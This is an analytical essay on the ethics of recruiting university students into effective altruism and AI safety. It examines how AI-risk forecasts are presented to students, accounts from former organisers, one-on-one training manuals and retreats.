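The argument from short timelines is harder to dismiss, because a shorter future could change the ratio of gain to damage. Suppose the 300 units of damage consist of 30 a year for ten years. If everything will be decided in three years, the damage is only 90, and the break-even chance rises to 11%. But a recruit would also have only three years to do good. If her 10 units came to 1 a year, she would now contribute only 3, and the break-even chance would return to 3.3%. If she needs the first year for training, it falls to 2.2%. Short timelines favour pressure only if recruits become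 useful faster than a scandal does its damage. Kairos now expects its best participants to be useful within a year, which helps the case for pressure somewhat, but a scandal could put students off within a week.

People in a hurry also can't reopen every question each term, and an organisation has to act on its best guess at some point. But Ruth's decision needs much less time than a debate about the whole field. If she takes three months to think and has three years of useful work ahead of her, she loses about 8% of that work. That loss matters, but it may be worth accepting if people who decide in a hurry are more likely to regret it and leave.

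### Honest urgency and alarming dates

An organiser who thinks time is short should say so, since hiding it would also mislead students, but she has to choose how to say it. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports two versions of the same worry from September 2026. Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade.

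Nate Soares is far more pessimistic. He is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to stop the training of general-purpose AI. International Business Times' *Former Google Engineer Believes AI Could Wipe Out Humanity Within 10 Years* gives his figure and notes that it is a personal assessment without scientific consensus behind it. Students also see forecasts of when AGI will arrive. In *How do I plan my life in a world with rapid AI development*, an undergraduate due to graduate in 2028 quotes figures from the forecasting websites Manifold and Metaculus.

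| Forecaster | Event | By when | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | AI kills everyone | End of the decade | "Could" |
| Hubinger | AI kills everyone | Within ten years | Above 10% |
| Soares | AI kills everyone | In less than ten years | Above 50% |
| Manifold, as the student quotes it | AGI | Before 2028 | About 48% |
| Metaculus, as the student quotes it | AGI | 2030 | About even |

Coxon's and Hubinger's statements are easy to confuse because both mention a decade, but Coxon's deadline is about 2030 and Hubinger's is 2036. Coxon's "could" would fit a chance of 1% or of 60%, a range too wide for a student to plan around. Hubinger's figure is still frightening, but it also implies that he may see up to a 90% chance that humanity survives the next ten years, by which time Ruth would be in her late twenties and might want her degree.

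Both men also said that current models are not an extinction threat. An organiser who put "AI could kill us all by 2030" on a poster would be quoting Coxon accurately, but would be leaving out this caveat and the fact that his dates refer to different things. Coxon later told the Wall Street Journal that things could be out of control by the end of next year, and told WIRED that colleagues saw the next year or two as "crunch time". A group that took the nearest date from each interview would give students the impression that everyone will be dead by the end of 2027, which he did not claim.

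To convey urgency honestly, an organiser would need to tell Ruth what the event is, who made the forecast, how likely they think it is and how much other informed people disagree, including people outside the field. Hubinger and Soares differ by a factor of about five, but both are very worried, so quoting only them would make the debate look narrower than it is. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, called predictions of armageddon irresponsible, although he has a commercial interest in saying so. The organiser can add that she finds the worried side more convincing, and why. She should also distinguish AGI from extinction, because a 48% chance of AGI before 2028 doesn't mean a 48% chance of extinction.

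### Students who left their degrees

Some students have left university because of these dates. Alice Blair, who enrolled at MIT in 2023, told Forbes she was concerned that she "might not be alive to graduate because of AGI", according to Futurism's *AGI In the Sky*. She thinks most scenarios end in human extinction. She now works as a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety and has no plans to return to MIT. Adam Kaufman left a physics and computer science degree at Harvard to work full-time at Redwood Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems. *No Fate But What We Make*, a blog post that relays press reports, describes a "dropout wave" at MIT and Harvard but gives only these two examples.

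Neither case shows that recruiters pushed anyone out of university. Blair had hoped to meet other people interested in making AI safe, so she was probably worried already. Both found jobs in the field, so their choice was less reckless than it may sound, but students who left and found nothing are less likely to appear in the press. An organiser who tells Ruth about Blair and Kaufman is using them as social proof. Their choices show how strongly they believe the forecasts, but give her no independent evidence that the forecasts are right. The same is true of Soares, who has paid nothing into his retirement account for about ten years. If he is wrong, he has lost some savings, but someone who gave up a degree in 2016 for the same reason might have spent those ten years without one.

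Students also hear an argument about automation that doesn't depend on extinction. Briefly's *MIT Student Drops Out Because She Says AGI Will Kill Everyone* quotes the view that, if AI will automate a career by the end of the decade, each year in college is "one year subtracted from your short career". This reasoning holds if the date is right, but if automation comes twenty years later, a student who left early has gained a year or two of work and may spend those extra twenty years competing with graduates.

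The undergraduate who quoted Manifold and Metaculus was considering dropping out or changing majors. The student wanted to help with AI safety but doubted they had the potential to be a "genius AI researcher", and expected to finish a PhD in 2031 at the earliest. If AGI arrives before 2028, which Manifold's users then considered about as likely as not, the PhD would come too late to help prepare for it. Very short timelines are therefore a better reason to recruit people who already have the skills than to hurry first-year students, unless those students can do useful work without years of training.

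## What former organisers and participants report

One of the most detailed complaints about university recruiting comes from Dave Banerjee, a student who did it himself. *University EA Groups Need Fixing* (Banerjee, 2023) explains why he resigned as president of Columbia University's EA group and stepped away from the movement. He warned readers that disillusionment and a feeling of betrayal had made his writing more aggressive than he first intended. Several people who ran EA's programmes or had founded parts of the movement replied in the comments. Other organisers replied too, and their own experiences ranged from matching everything he described to matching none of it.

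### Three months from newcomer to convert

Banerjee first heard of the club as a first-year, along with a rumour that it was a cult. A friend was taking its introductory course, the Arete Fellowship, and had something interesting to report each week, so Banerjee took it in the spring. He loved it, and felt he had found people who cared about improving the world and disliked what he calls Columbia's sellout culture as much as he did. When he asked the organisers how to get more involved, they told him about EA Global in San Francisco and a retreat for longtermist community builders. He went to both three months after joining.

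At the conference he had about thirty one-on-ones and felt welcome. At the retreat he felt lost, because people were discussing ideas he knew nothing about, and he mostly nodded and said they made sense. He told himself not to change his mind too much after any one conversation. But almost everyone he talked to thought AI safety was the most important problem, and he went home a longtermist who agreed with them. After several months and a second reading of some well-known criticisms of EA, he concluded that he "got duped".

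His caution about single conversations was sensible, but a long run of them can still mislead someone. Suppose a student initially thinks there is a 1% chance that AI is the world's most important problem, and each person who tells her it is counts as weak evidence, multiplying the odds by 1.2. One conversation raises her estimate to 1.2%, and thirty raise it to about 70%. That would be reasonable if the thirty people had reached their views independently. If they all got them from the same few books and from each other, their opinions together should count for little more than one, and her estimate should still be near 1%.

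William MacAskill, one of EA's founders, replied that he too had felt social pressure to hold particular beliefs, including high estimates of the risk from AI. He worried that he would have very different views if he had been in a different social circle. A former organiser at Yale wrote that nearly everyone they knew who had been around EA long enough to run a university group had eventually faced the same worry. Some left, and others stayed and tried to correct for it.

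Banerjee also says that, at the retreat and afterwards, people approved when he called himself a longtermist who cared about AI safety and didn't ask why, but he had to justify his doubts once he had them. Other commenters remembered the opposite. One had felt that senior people took him less seriously when he agreed with them for sloppy reasons, and another reported being pressed by senior people in the San Francisco Bay Area to explain the worry about AI and answer counterarguments. A third suggested that mainly student leaders reward poor reasoning. If so, the least experienced students get the least scrutiny, because they meet student leaders first.

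### Two students out of five

Banerjee became president soon after the retreat. In the last week of an Arete Fellowship he was leading, he says he asked the participants which problem they thought most pressing. Two chose AI safety, two chose global health and one chose climate change. Neither of the two who chose AI safety had studied AI or worked on it. He now thinks he should have taken their answer as a sign that something had gone wrong and helped them examine it. Instead he encouraged them to apply for conferences, workshops and advanced courses, and did not follow up with the other three.

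One commenter rightly said that two out of five was not very strong evidence of groupthink. With so small a group, the usual 95% confidence interval for the underlying share runs from about 5% to 85%. The result also can't show why the two students answered as they did. The same commenter thought it would be more informative to ask whether they could explain their reasons in their own words or only repeated phrases they had heard.

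Another commenter questioned whether students need a background in AI before they rank AI risk first, since few people who think climate change is the most important problem have studied climate science, and few who say global poverty have studied development economics. Banerjee had tried to answer this by saying that unfamiliar causes need more evidence than mainstream ones. The commenter replied that this amounts to deferring to society at large, which doesn't choose its priorities very reliably either. Banerjee's rule has some merit, because a student who picks a mainstream cause has usually heard people argue about it for years, whereas one who learned of AI risk three weeks ago has heard about it mostly from her discussion leader.

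His follow-up matters more than the count. An organiser who keeps in touch with the two students who chose AI but not the other three ends up with a group in which everybody puts AI first, without having changed anyone's mind. Banerjee also describes this process in general terms. He thinks the students who stay after the course are those who liked the weeks on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster), longtermism and AI. Students who cared more about animals or global health may wrongly decide that EA has no place for them. Over the years, the group turns into a "factory" for people who want to work on existential risk.

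He sets out the eight weeks of the course as a parody. The first three cover the chance to do good, the large differences between charities, and empathy for animals. Then the tone changes:

- In week four the world might end, and students should take this more seriously than anything so far.
- Week five is longtermism, and anyone who finds it strange should "take ideas more seriously".
- In week six AI is going to kill everyone, and 80,000 Hours thinks the students should work on it.
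- Week seven is for the students' own opinions, but the discussion leader lectures anyone who criticises EA.
- Week eight sends them off to conferences, retreats and the Bay Area.

Banerjee admits that his account is exaggerated but thinks it is close to what happens when a new, excited organiser leads the course. A commenter who had attended Arete seminars at Ivy League universities saw what looked like fairly sophisticated evaluation of the arguments. The commenter added that evaluating an argument and deferring to the people who make it can look much the same from outside, and that most students do some of each.

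Banerjee cautions that he probably overestimates how much discussion leaders influence students. He suspects that most people who become highly engaged arrived with a similar outlook. This considerably weakens the accusation of manipulation, but not his complaint about who gets the organisers' attention.

Another defence is that AI ought to dominate if it is where people can do the most good. One commenter who argued this was puzzled that as many readers disagreed as agreed. The best reply was that Banerjee objects to how groups present themselves. A group that offers to help students find their own answer and then steers them towards an approved one misleads them, even if the approved answer is correct. A group could avoid this by saying openly that it is about AI.

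### Why retreats worked on him

Banerjee thinks retreats "disable people's epistemic immune system", by which he means the ordinary wariness that stops people from accepting strange ideas too quickly. He attributes this partly to the setting. A newcomer is in an unfamiliar place among people who seem to know each other, and disagreeing with an organiser draws attention to her, so she keeps quiet or hides her doubts to fit in. He also blames the lack of time to check claims. For five days she hears confident claims about subjects she knows little about. To check them she would have to sit in her room and read, but everyone has told her that the point of the event is to talk to people, so she has to trust what she hears. If she does the reading at home a week later, she has already formed a belief and has to be argued out of it.

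One commenter wrote that this matched their own retreat "almost disconcertingly", and that they had felt like the only person who experienced it that way. Another had worked with the Center for Applied Rationality, whose reasoning workshops deliberately used an intense atmosphere to make people more open to changing their minds. The commenter considered this inherently risky but acceptable because the staff taught methods of thinking and never pushed a conclusion, even though many of them were convinced of the danger from AI. The commenter became considerably less willing to support the existing system of university recruiting after learning that university retreats used the same atmosphere to move students towards a particular cause. This account is better evidence for Banerjee's theory than another unhappy participant's would be, because the commenter had worked with the technique and knew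 its purpose.

But Banerjee's own retreat fits his theory badly. As president, he hosted one for students from Columbia, Cornell, New York University and the University of Pennsylvania, all of whom were still taking the introductory course or had just finished it. He thought the social side went well, but he didn't persuade anyone to take EA seriously. He felt that he had failed as an organiser, although he knew that persuading them wasn't supposed to be the aim. If retreats disabled people's defences on their own, some of these students should have been persuaded. One possible explanation is that the proportion of believers at a retreat matters most. Nearly everyone at his retreat was new, while in California he had been a beginner among people who already agreed with each other.

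Jessica McCurdy, who led CEA's university groups team, gave the fullest reply. She apologised to Banerjee, noting that he had attended one of CEA's summits, and called retreats "high-variance", meaning they can go very well or very badly. She rejected the idea that they work mainly by weakening people's judgement. She said that people rarely have time in ordinary life to consider big ideas and whether to change what they do as a result, and that a retreat gives them that time and introduces them to people who have made such changes. Her own first few retreats were intense, and she often felt that she didn't belong, which she thought was bad, but she didn't regret going. She was glad to have had another community to return to, where people could push back on the ideas.

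Banerjee and McCurdy disagree most about whether retreats provide time to think. She thinks they do, and he remembers having none. Both could be right about different events, or about different people at the same event. A programme with two free afternoons and a reading list of objections would address his criticism better than any general defence of retreats.

His retreat in California gives a mixed result on the earlier tests for manipulation. Its purpose was plain, since he had applied to a retreat for longtermist community builders, and he reports no lies. But leaving early would have been hard for a student who had flown across the country, and five days among friendly, confident people with no time to read would help a weak case as much as a strong one. Under Robert Noggle's 1996 account of manipulation, the other participants did not manipulate him if they sincerely thought his reactions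 were appropriate. They might still have done so under Michael Klenk's account, which depends on whether they cared if he was responding to reasons.

### Saying the right thing to get support

A commenter who had helped restart an EA club at another university described leaving for much the same reasons as Banerjee. Almost every regular member, including the president, focused on AI safety, and the others would not discuss criticisms of it. Members who put AI first seemed to find it easier to get recognition from senior people in the city, make friends in the movement and get money from EA organisations. The commenter felt sure of getting funds from CEA too, "as long as I lied and said I prioritized AI safety/Existential risk". The commenter wasn't willing to lie, and drifted away from people they had enjoyed being around.

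This is a serious claim, but the commenter apparently never tested it by applying and giving different answers. McCurdy's description of how CEA chose groups to support suggests otherwise. Interviewers presented applicants with several counterarguments, and the most common reason for rejecting a group was, roughly, that its organisers agreed with EA's ideas without understanding them or the important arguments about them. She acknowledged that the interviews missed some of these people, and that CEA sometimes knowingly accepted others because students are still learning.

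Her account doesn't fully answer the complaint. An interviewer who rejects believers for failing to explain their views may still favour a believer who can explain them over an equally well-informed sceptic. To find out, CEA would have to compare acceptance rates for applicants with different priorities. McCurdy was also speaking only for CEA. Most of the pay for organisers' time, which Banerjee thought far too generous, came from a separate Open Philanthropy fellowship in which CEA had no part.

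Some newcomers believed there was a right answer about which cause to put first, whatever the funders intended. One commenter described talking to a fairly new member of a university group who said they "should" believe that longtermism or AI safety came first. When asked what they actually thought, they said mental health, and seemed guilty and afraid of being judged.

### MacAskill's proposal to separate AI safety

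MacAskill thought local groups made the problem worse because organisers want to succeed, and it is easier to count new AI safety researchers than people who have thought deeply and reached their own conclusions. He added that leading researchers were often much less certain than the mood of the movement suggested. Most of those at the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford, were sceptical of the claim that AI threatens human existence. He called longtermism "highly non-obvious" and a focus on near-term AI risk even more so.

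He mainly suggested that AI safety should have its own movement. Global health and animal welfare already had movements independent of EA, whereas AI safety had largely developed within it. He wanted more money and effort to go into AI safety but feared it would end up "eating EA". With separate organisations, EA could go back to asking how people can do the most good, and AI could be one of several answers.

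Some commenters objected. One had come to AI safety through EA's principles and thought that pushing such people out would betray the movement. Another feared that separate conferences and groups would further reduce the variety of opinion, because people who disagreed about AI would no longer meet.

Student groups have since largely separated, with Kairos supporting the AI safety ones and CEA the others. This answers Banerjee's complaint about steering, since an AI safety club is open about its subject, but not his complaint about retreats. If anything, a beginner at an AI safety workshop is more likely to be surrounded by people who agree with each other, because the students who would have argued for global health have no reason to come.

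### The people who stayed away

Banerjee wrote about how recruiting affected people who joined. Theo Hawking's *Bad Omens in Current Community Building*, written fifteen months earlier in May 2022, is about people it put off. It begins with four of Hawking's friends and Hawking's own first encounter with EA.

| Person | Contact with EA | Reason for staying away |
|---|---|---|
| A friend in a career that 80,000 Hours rates very highly | One introductory talk | She felt that she couldn't join by halves |
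| A friend at another university | The introductory fellowship | Organisers thanked him for his criticism, never answered it, and built on the claims he doubted |
| A statistician who may become a trader and give some of his income to charity | No events that Hawking knows of | He calls EA a cult |
| A friend who works on one of EA's present-day causes | Hawking told her about it and gave her a book | She never came across an event in her area |
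| Hawking | Looked into the local group as a student | The offer of a walk and career advice with a committee member seemed too friendly |

These cases show different faults. Only the friend at another university had been through a whole recruitment programme, and his complaint is the clearest. The statistician was reacting to a reputation that Hawking says was common among mathematicians at their university. The friend with the book is an example of too little outreach, and an organiser could fairly cite her as a reason to do more.

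After asking around about the student group, Hawking heard confident claims that EA wanted to trick people into signing away their future income, and kept away. Hawking later became interested in rationality and made friends with older members of the movement. They never tried to convert anyone, but they reasoned carefully and were interesting to talk to, and Hawking gradually came around to EA. Hawking thinks this would have happened much sooner without the encounter at university.

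Hawking builds a model from such cases, using two invented students. Alice has met communists, the alt-right and cryptocurrency enthusiasts, so she expects anyone with a new worldview to have arguments she can't answer on the spot, and she suspends judgement. At the first session of the course she disputes an assumption, the discussion leaders thank her and carry on, and she is unimpressed. Bob is aimless and secretly wants someone to tell him what to do with his life. The arguments amaze him. He isn't sure they are right and wouldn't know how to tell, but he wants them to be, because then he could be a good person doing important work among friends. An organiser who hopes for more committed members will find Bob more rewarding to talk to, and Bob may soon become an organiser himself.

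Hawking worries that a slight preference for Bobs adds up when it is repeated in many groups over many years, even if groups don't drive away every critic. For example, if Alice has an 80% chance of staying on at each of four stages of recruitment and Bob has a 90% chance, a difference nobody would notice much at any single stage, then about 41% of Alices and 66% of Bobs reach the end.

A commenter called Alice and Bob "the merest speculation" and invented Cindy, a sharp sceptic who finds EA attractive, and Dennis, an aimless believer who leaves for another club's table. McCurdy sounds rather like Cindy. She says that openness to argument was part of what drew her to EA, and that she loved how sceptical her group was about everything, when many other communities on campus refused to consider certain arguments. One such case doesn't refute Hawking's model, which concerns proportions, but it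 shows that the filter can also work in the opposite direction.

James, an organiser at the Global Challenges Project, agreed that groups tend to favour people who already share their views, but said this was because student leaders have coursework and only a few hours a week for outreach, and talking to a Bob takes less patience. In his experience most groups were small, rather chaotic and not very good at pursuing any target, so he doubted that pressure to produce committed members was causing much of the harm. Hawking's account implies that funders should change what they praise, while James's implies that they should give groups more help so that organisers have time to talk to Alice. James also said that he argued unconvincingly in his early days because EA's conclusions seemed so obvious to him that he couldn't see why others didn't agree at once.

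An organiser from Cambridge, England, estimated that 1 to 2% of the people who walked past the EA table at a fair for new students thought EA was a cult. Volunteers at an affiliated group's table just past it had overheard about ten groups of three people saying so, out of 2,000 to 3,000 passers-by. The estimate probably understates the reaction among people who talked to the EA volunteers, since most passers-by would not have stopped, and the listeners could only count people who spoke within earshot. Friends of friends later told the organiser that the free books, all by longstanding members of the community, felt like doctrine. Someone had made the same point to an EA group in London in 2018, comparing the books to free Bibles.

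### How far to trust these accounts

Banerjee and Hawking are not independent witnesses, because Banerjee reread Hawking's *Bad Omens*, among other criticisms, before he decided that the retreat had misled him. His memories of the retreat are his own, but he may have taken part of his explanation from Hawking. The many commenters who recognised their own experience had also just read his explanation. A student can adopt a view of her former friends too readily from the people around her, just as she can adopt a view of AI.

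Banerjee was more likely to be fair about his own mistakes than about other people's, because an angry former member has a motive to exaggerate what others did to him but no motive to invent three students he neglected. *Long-Term Commitment*, an essay by Stephen Dames in the April 2023 issue of the Columbia student magazine The Blue and White, describes a session of the Arete Fellowship that Dames sat in on and Banerjee was helping to lead. Banerjee, still president, told Dames that most of his donations went to animal welfare and that he found it very hard to weigh the suffering of farmed animals against existential risks. So he had doubts before he resigned, and he could voice them to a campus magazine while he was president.

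Dames also interviewed two students who had taken the course and moved on. Carol Chen disliked the emphasis on measurable goals and couldn't see herself as an AI researcher. Soham Mehta thought longtermism gave people a permanent excuse not to care about present poverty, since there will always be more people in the future. Both left because they disagreed with the ideas, and neither complains of pressure in the essay. Banerjee's account of who stays fits their departures better than his account of how people are converted does. Mehta did recall a flattering argument from members, that a few exceptional people produce most human progress and Columbia students were therefore worth concentrating on. He also called the members very kind, with little artifice. Dames picked up the group's jargon within weeks but came away unconvinced by its arguments, though rather moved by its sincerity.

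Volunteered testimony is a poor guide to how common these experiences are. Students who enjoyed a retreat rarely write about it, and students who left after one meeting rarely read the EA Forum. Hawking points out that organisers almost never learn why someone didn't come back, and that students who are asked may give whatever answer ends the conversation. The first gap makes bad experiences look more common than they are and the second makes them look rarer, and the posts alone can't show which effect is larger.

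The universities are also a narrow selection. Banerjee drew on his knowledge of Columbia and on conversations with organisers at other selective American universities, and he said he didn't have the whole picture. An organiser at the University of Waterloo in Canada had seen none of what he described. That group ran no introductory course, paid nobody and supported student projects such as a cheap air purifier, and its organiser suggested "Columbia EA Needs Fixing" as a more accurate title. Someone who led online courses for CEA thought participants there felt freer to disagree because they had no local group to impress. Some of them went into AI safety, and others into climate change, biological risks or founding charities. These replies come from volunteers too, but they suggest that the trouble depends on how a group works, and that a group can avoid it.

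Most of the accounts date from 2022 and 2023, when money was plentiful and many organisers were new. About two and a half years after Hawking's post, a professional who had encountered the movement six months earlier commented that most of the problems remained, especially the "hive mentality", the heavy focus on students and the dominance of AI safety. Columbia EA (2025) was still recruiting that September, inviting students to apply for another eight-week Arete Fellowship with a Sunday deadline and decisions the next day.

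None of these people describes a club devoted only to AI safety, the kind that has grown fastest since, so their accounts can't show whether beginners in such clubs have the same problems.

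## What organisers were taught: one-on-ones, scripts and retreats

Former members can describe what happened to them, but they rarely know whether an organiser was following advice or improvising. Training manuals help with this because they show what experienced organisers wanted new ones to do. The manuals are weaker evidence of what student volunteers did with a few spare hours a week, or of whether it worked.

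### The invitation

*Guide to Successful 1-1s* (Thomas, 2018) explained to volunteers in Oxford's EA group how to hold private talks with members. Thomas also wrote a version for groups elsewhere, and *One on ones*, a page in CEA's online library for organisers, refers readers to Oxford's advice. Newcomers get a friendly half-hour talk, while people who have already taken part in something get a "mentor" talk, often an hour long.

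Organisers find newcomers through sign-up forms, talks and book loans. If they are short of time, they can invite only the people who seem most promising, such as those who pick up a book. They then write to each regular about once a term, and more often to anyone especially keen. Thomas tells organisers to put engaged members first because it matters more to get some people all the way through the funnel than to move everyone along one stage.

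The Oxford template for a first email suggests a coffee or a walk to chat about EA, the local group, "which global problem is most pressing to work on", or anything else. The template for other groups leaves out the global problem, but the guide still lists a question about it for the conversation, so that the organiser can stress how much the choice of problem matters. The Oxford wording was franker, though the omission is small because a student who accepts coffee from an EA group can't be very surprised to hear about EA. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Meet EAs over coffee* tells organisers to make sure people know beforehand what the conversation is about, and an organiser who does so passes the openness test. Thomas and CEA also worry that the student will think the meeting is a date.

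### The questions

Thomas wants a first talk to be friendly above all. Thomas advises organisers to correct misconceptions and discuss objections without attacking people's views or trying to win arguments. They should practise their answers beforehand in their own words.

The mentor talk has more purpose. Thomas recommends asking Ruth which problems she thinks are most urgent, and why, because she then has to explain her reasoning. If the organiser asks whether she has thought about cause prioritisation, she can just say yes. The organiser listens for arguments she hasn't come across and sends her something to read, much as a good university tutor would.

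The Oxford version of the guide calls the organiser "the grease" that reduces friction on the way to becoming a more engaged EA. If someone is stuck because they haven't engaged with longtermism, for example, the organiser sends articles and talks about it. The metaphor assumes that students should become more engaged, and it doesn't fit a student who has read the arguments and rejects them. The Oxford version also tells volunteers to find out which arguments *for* EA's ideas a student has missed, while the public version has them look for arguments for and against, and warns against lecturing people and pushing ideas. Both aim for deeper engagement, but only the public version clearly allows for a student who hears the other side and agrees with it.

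The suggested reading covers a broad range of causes, including global health, farmed animals and wild animals. Organisers are told to send Ruth one piece on the cause she likes and another on a different cause. On AI, the list includes 80,000 Hours' case for working on the problem and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, but no critic of either.

### The career talk

Local Career Advice Network's *Career 1-1 Framework & Techniques* trained EA organisers to give careers advice with a standard coaching method called GROW. The letters stand for goal, reality, obstacles and options, and way forward. Suppose Ruth is choosing between two summer jobs. Her adviser would:

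1. ask what she wants from the conversation, without forcing her to be precise too early;
2. ask what she has already tried and what is holding her back;
3. brainstorm widely with her and suggest things she might do;
4. help her turn one or two ideas into steps with dates, and discuss what might get in the way.

In the third step, the manual tells the adviser to "hold your advice lightly" and to accept it if the student does nothing. It also warns that a student who came for practical help may get little out of the talk if the adviser wants to discuss cause prioritisation. An adviser who followed this would let Ruth set the agenda and would widen her options.

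The difficulty comes in the manual's section on causes, which recommends broadening the problems that people consider because this might greatly change what they do, though it is harder with someone attached to one cause. The manual quotes Alex HT of Student Career Mentoring, a service that used one of its calls to explore problem areas. Alex made sure students understood the arguments for longtermism and other views, and accepted it if they still disagreed, but thought that much apparent disagreement came from bad explanations of longtermism. That is surely true of some students. But an adviser who assumes it of all of them will treat every objection as a misunderstanding, and Ruth will have no way to show that she understands longtermism and rejects it.

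The manual's problem-solving techniques carry a similar risk. It suggests one of them, aversion factoring, for people who hesitate over a cause or career. The technique means finding out exactly what puts a person off an idea. If Ruth discovers that she doesn't mind AI research but dreads moving to San Francisco, it has helped her. But if she doubts the argument for AI risk, her doubt is a reason to hesitate, and an adviser shouldn't treat it as an aversion to work around.

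After the talk, an adviser may introduce her to people in the field. The manual doesn't specify when to "gate-keep" and when to connect people. A contributor from the Singapore group reports usually wanting to help, even when the person was less "EA-aligned" than the contributor would like. Some gatekeeping is ordinary, since busy researchers can't meet every first-year student. But if introductions depend on agreement, students who sense this have a motive to agree, while others may wonder why nobody introduced them to anyone.

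None of these guides includes advice to disclose any stake the adviser has in the other person's decision. Both Oxford versions list "recruiting" among the aims of one-on-ones, by which Thomas means finding people for projects and committee posts. An organiser could tell Ruth that the group needs a treasurer. She has more need to know about the organiser's stake when a grant depends on members' career changes, as hbesceli described.

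*One on ones* warns that advisers can do harm by suggesting unsuitable careers, and tells organisers who feel unready to seek advice. It is more cautious about donations, telling organisers to offer a talk about giving only once a donor has shown interest, to give their opinions only if asked, and not to push other causes on someone who has already chosen one. This is partly tactical, because one conversation is unlikely to change a donor's mind and pushing may lose the chance to improve the gift. The page doesn't ask career advisers for the same restraint, although graduates often can't choose again the next year as donors can.

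### Books and notes

Thomas thinks much of the value of a talk comes from what the student reads afterwards, so the organiser offers to lend her a book and suggests meeting again to discuss it. Oxford's group lent books mainly to have a reason to get in touch a couple of months later, and didn't much mind whether they came back. The internal guide asks volunteers to offer books in a way that doesn't remind people of religious cults. A student who knew all this might still borrow the book but feel less obliged to meet again.

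The internal guide also tells volunteers to check HubSpot, which businesses use to keep track of customers, to see whether the student has borrowed a book. None of the other guides mentions a contact database. If the student's record contains only loans, it is much like a library record.

Notes on conversations are more personal. Local Career Advice Network asks advisers to write down after every call what they covered, what went well or badly and what to raise next time. *One on ones* suggests noting which links to send, and a commenter on Thomas's guide prefers a paper notebook because people find typing on a phone rude. Ruth can see the notebook but not what her adviser writes after the call. No guide tells the adviser to ask her permission or show her the notes. But none recommends recording her doubts for a colleague to work on either, so the manuals give little support to the idea that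 groups trained organisers to profile students.

### In favour of one-on-ones

In a one-on-one, an organiser can skip what the other person already knows and answer their particular objections, which a poster or lecture can't do. Someone who would never contradict a room full of believers may also do so over coffee. A commenter on Thomas's guide wanted to build rapport quickly so that people would feel able to say awkward things, such as that they had worked for years towards a job EAs think little of and would hate to give it up. Thomas also expects organisers to help members who feel guilty about not doing enough, and to remind them to look after themselves.

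Rapport can also make it harder to refuse. NETWORK Lobby's *One-on-Ones* (2026), a guide from an American Catholic campaign group, describes these meetings as a way to move supporters up a "ladder of engagement". Commons Library's *Organizing People Power and Change the One on One Meeting* advises organisers to spend most of the time on probing questions about the person's story and values, and counts the meeting a success if it ends in a commitment to work together. Campaigners are usually open about their cause, and a supporter who agrees to meet expects them to ask for something. The GROW method, by contrast, ends with a plan for the student's own goal. If a careers adviser counts Ruth's commitment to the group as success, she is in a campaigner's meeting without having been told.

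Organisers relied heavily on one-on-ones but had little evidence that they worked. A list of tips reposted by Giving Compass advised them to compare other projects with one-on-ones, so that a seven-hour project had to be worth at least seven talks, but it acknowledged that such tips rested mostly on anecdote. In October 2022 an organiser was still asking, in *What makes a good 1-1?*, whether the talks were "worth it". One newcomer replied that they had put off their own until they had done most of their career planning and had particular questions to ask. Waiting like this protects students better than most of the advice to organisers does, because they arrive with their own views.

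There is even less evidence of how these talks go in practice. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Avoiding some 1:1 pitfalls at EA Global/x* draws on conference feedback forms in which people described rude behaviour. Many of the quotations come from answers to a question about the least valuable part of the event, so they can show that bad meetings happen but not how often.

### Levin's case for retreats

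*University Groups Should Do More Retreats* (tlevin, 2022) argued that weekend retreats should be a top priority for university groups, and perhaps the first. Trevor Levin, who posts as tlevin, had helped run a retreat for Harvard's EA group. He wrote that people at conferences kept telling him they had roughly accepted EA's reasoning for some time but changed their plans only after a retreat.

Levin's explanation was that high-achieving students choose careers mainly by identity, and that in a classroom they discuss ideas without expecting to act on them. He had thought of himself as a public policy generalist and needed to feel safe before he could stop seeing himself that way. He thought a weekend away gave students time to reconsider and friends who had already made the change, so a shift that might have taken months or years could happen in a day or two.

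He had heard these stories at EA conferences, where he was unlikely to meet people whom a retreat had put off. His point about identity also raises a problem, because if friendship and a new self-image change careers when arguments don't, they could do so for a weak cause too. Levin can reply that the people he has in mind already believed the arguments and lacked only the nerve or the time to act. That reply is much weaker for a student who has just finished the introductory course.

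His rules for designing a retreat can therefore help one student and disadvantage another:

| Rule | For a student who already agrees | For a student with doubts |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomers make up less than half | She can question people who know the subject | Most of the people she meets know the arguments better than she does |
| At least one night away, preferably two | Long conversations have time to develop | Leaving early takes effort |
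| Early in term or on a long weekend, ideally in autumn | She has fewer deadlines | She hears the case while her plans are most open |
| Plenty of walks and one-on-ones | She gets advice on her own plans | She can object in private, but nobody else hears the answer |
| A theme that ambitious people can make a difference | She gains confidence | She may take the compliment for an argument |

Levin also recommended natural settings, especially ones with a visible horizon, and one EA professional for every ten guests. He was less sure about setting aside time for people to think alone, although reflection was one of his main reasons for holding retreats.

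The post's first rule was originally stronger. On the day the post appeared, a commenter quoted a version in which the rule was to have lots of people already "on board" with EA, including some "at least moderately charismatic people". The current rule is to have people who are knowledgeable about EA, and it doesn't mention charisma. A well-informed sceptic would therefore count under the new wording but not the old.

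Another commenter said retreats had given them many contacts but hadn't made them more motivated, and asked how many people changed their plans. Levin guessed, without much confidence, that the typical guest became slightly more involved and that 5 to 10% shifted their priorities greatly. His example was someone who arrived thinking EA was a cool way to look at climate policy and left alarmed about existential risk. At the Harvard retreat, with about 32 guests, his guess would mean two or three people. He had no comparison group, so he couldn't tell how many would have changed anyway.

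The same commenter wondered whether a series of walks on campus would provide most of the benefit. Levin thought not, because walks lack "sustained interaction in a self-contained social world". Banerjee blamed much the same feature of his California retreat for his conversion.

### Why he withdrew it

In August 2023 Levin wrote that he basically no longer endorsed the post. He now wanted university groups to focus on helping people learn and become excellent at useful work, mostly through discussion and shared study on campus. He based this partly on what he thought had made Harvard's AI safety group successful. In a note at the top of the post, he wrote that Banerjee was right about the role of retreats in the groups' problems, but in a comment underneath he allowed only that there was "some merit" in Banerjee's criticism.

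His other reasons were practical. Retreats cost more than he had realised, and he thought each should have a specific audience and purpose, such as introducing people interested in AI policy to people who work on it in Washington. He preferred to call such events workshops and still thought groups should consider running them.

He changed his view of what a student group is for, but in doing so he did not retract his claim that a weekend can change someone's plans. Kairos still makes nearly the same claim about its AI safety workshops.

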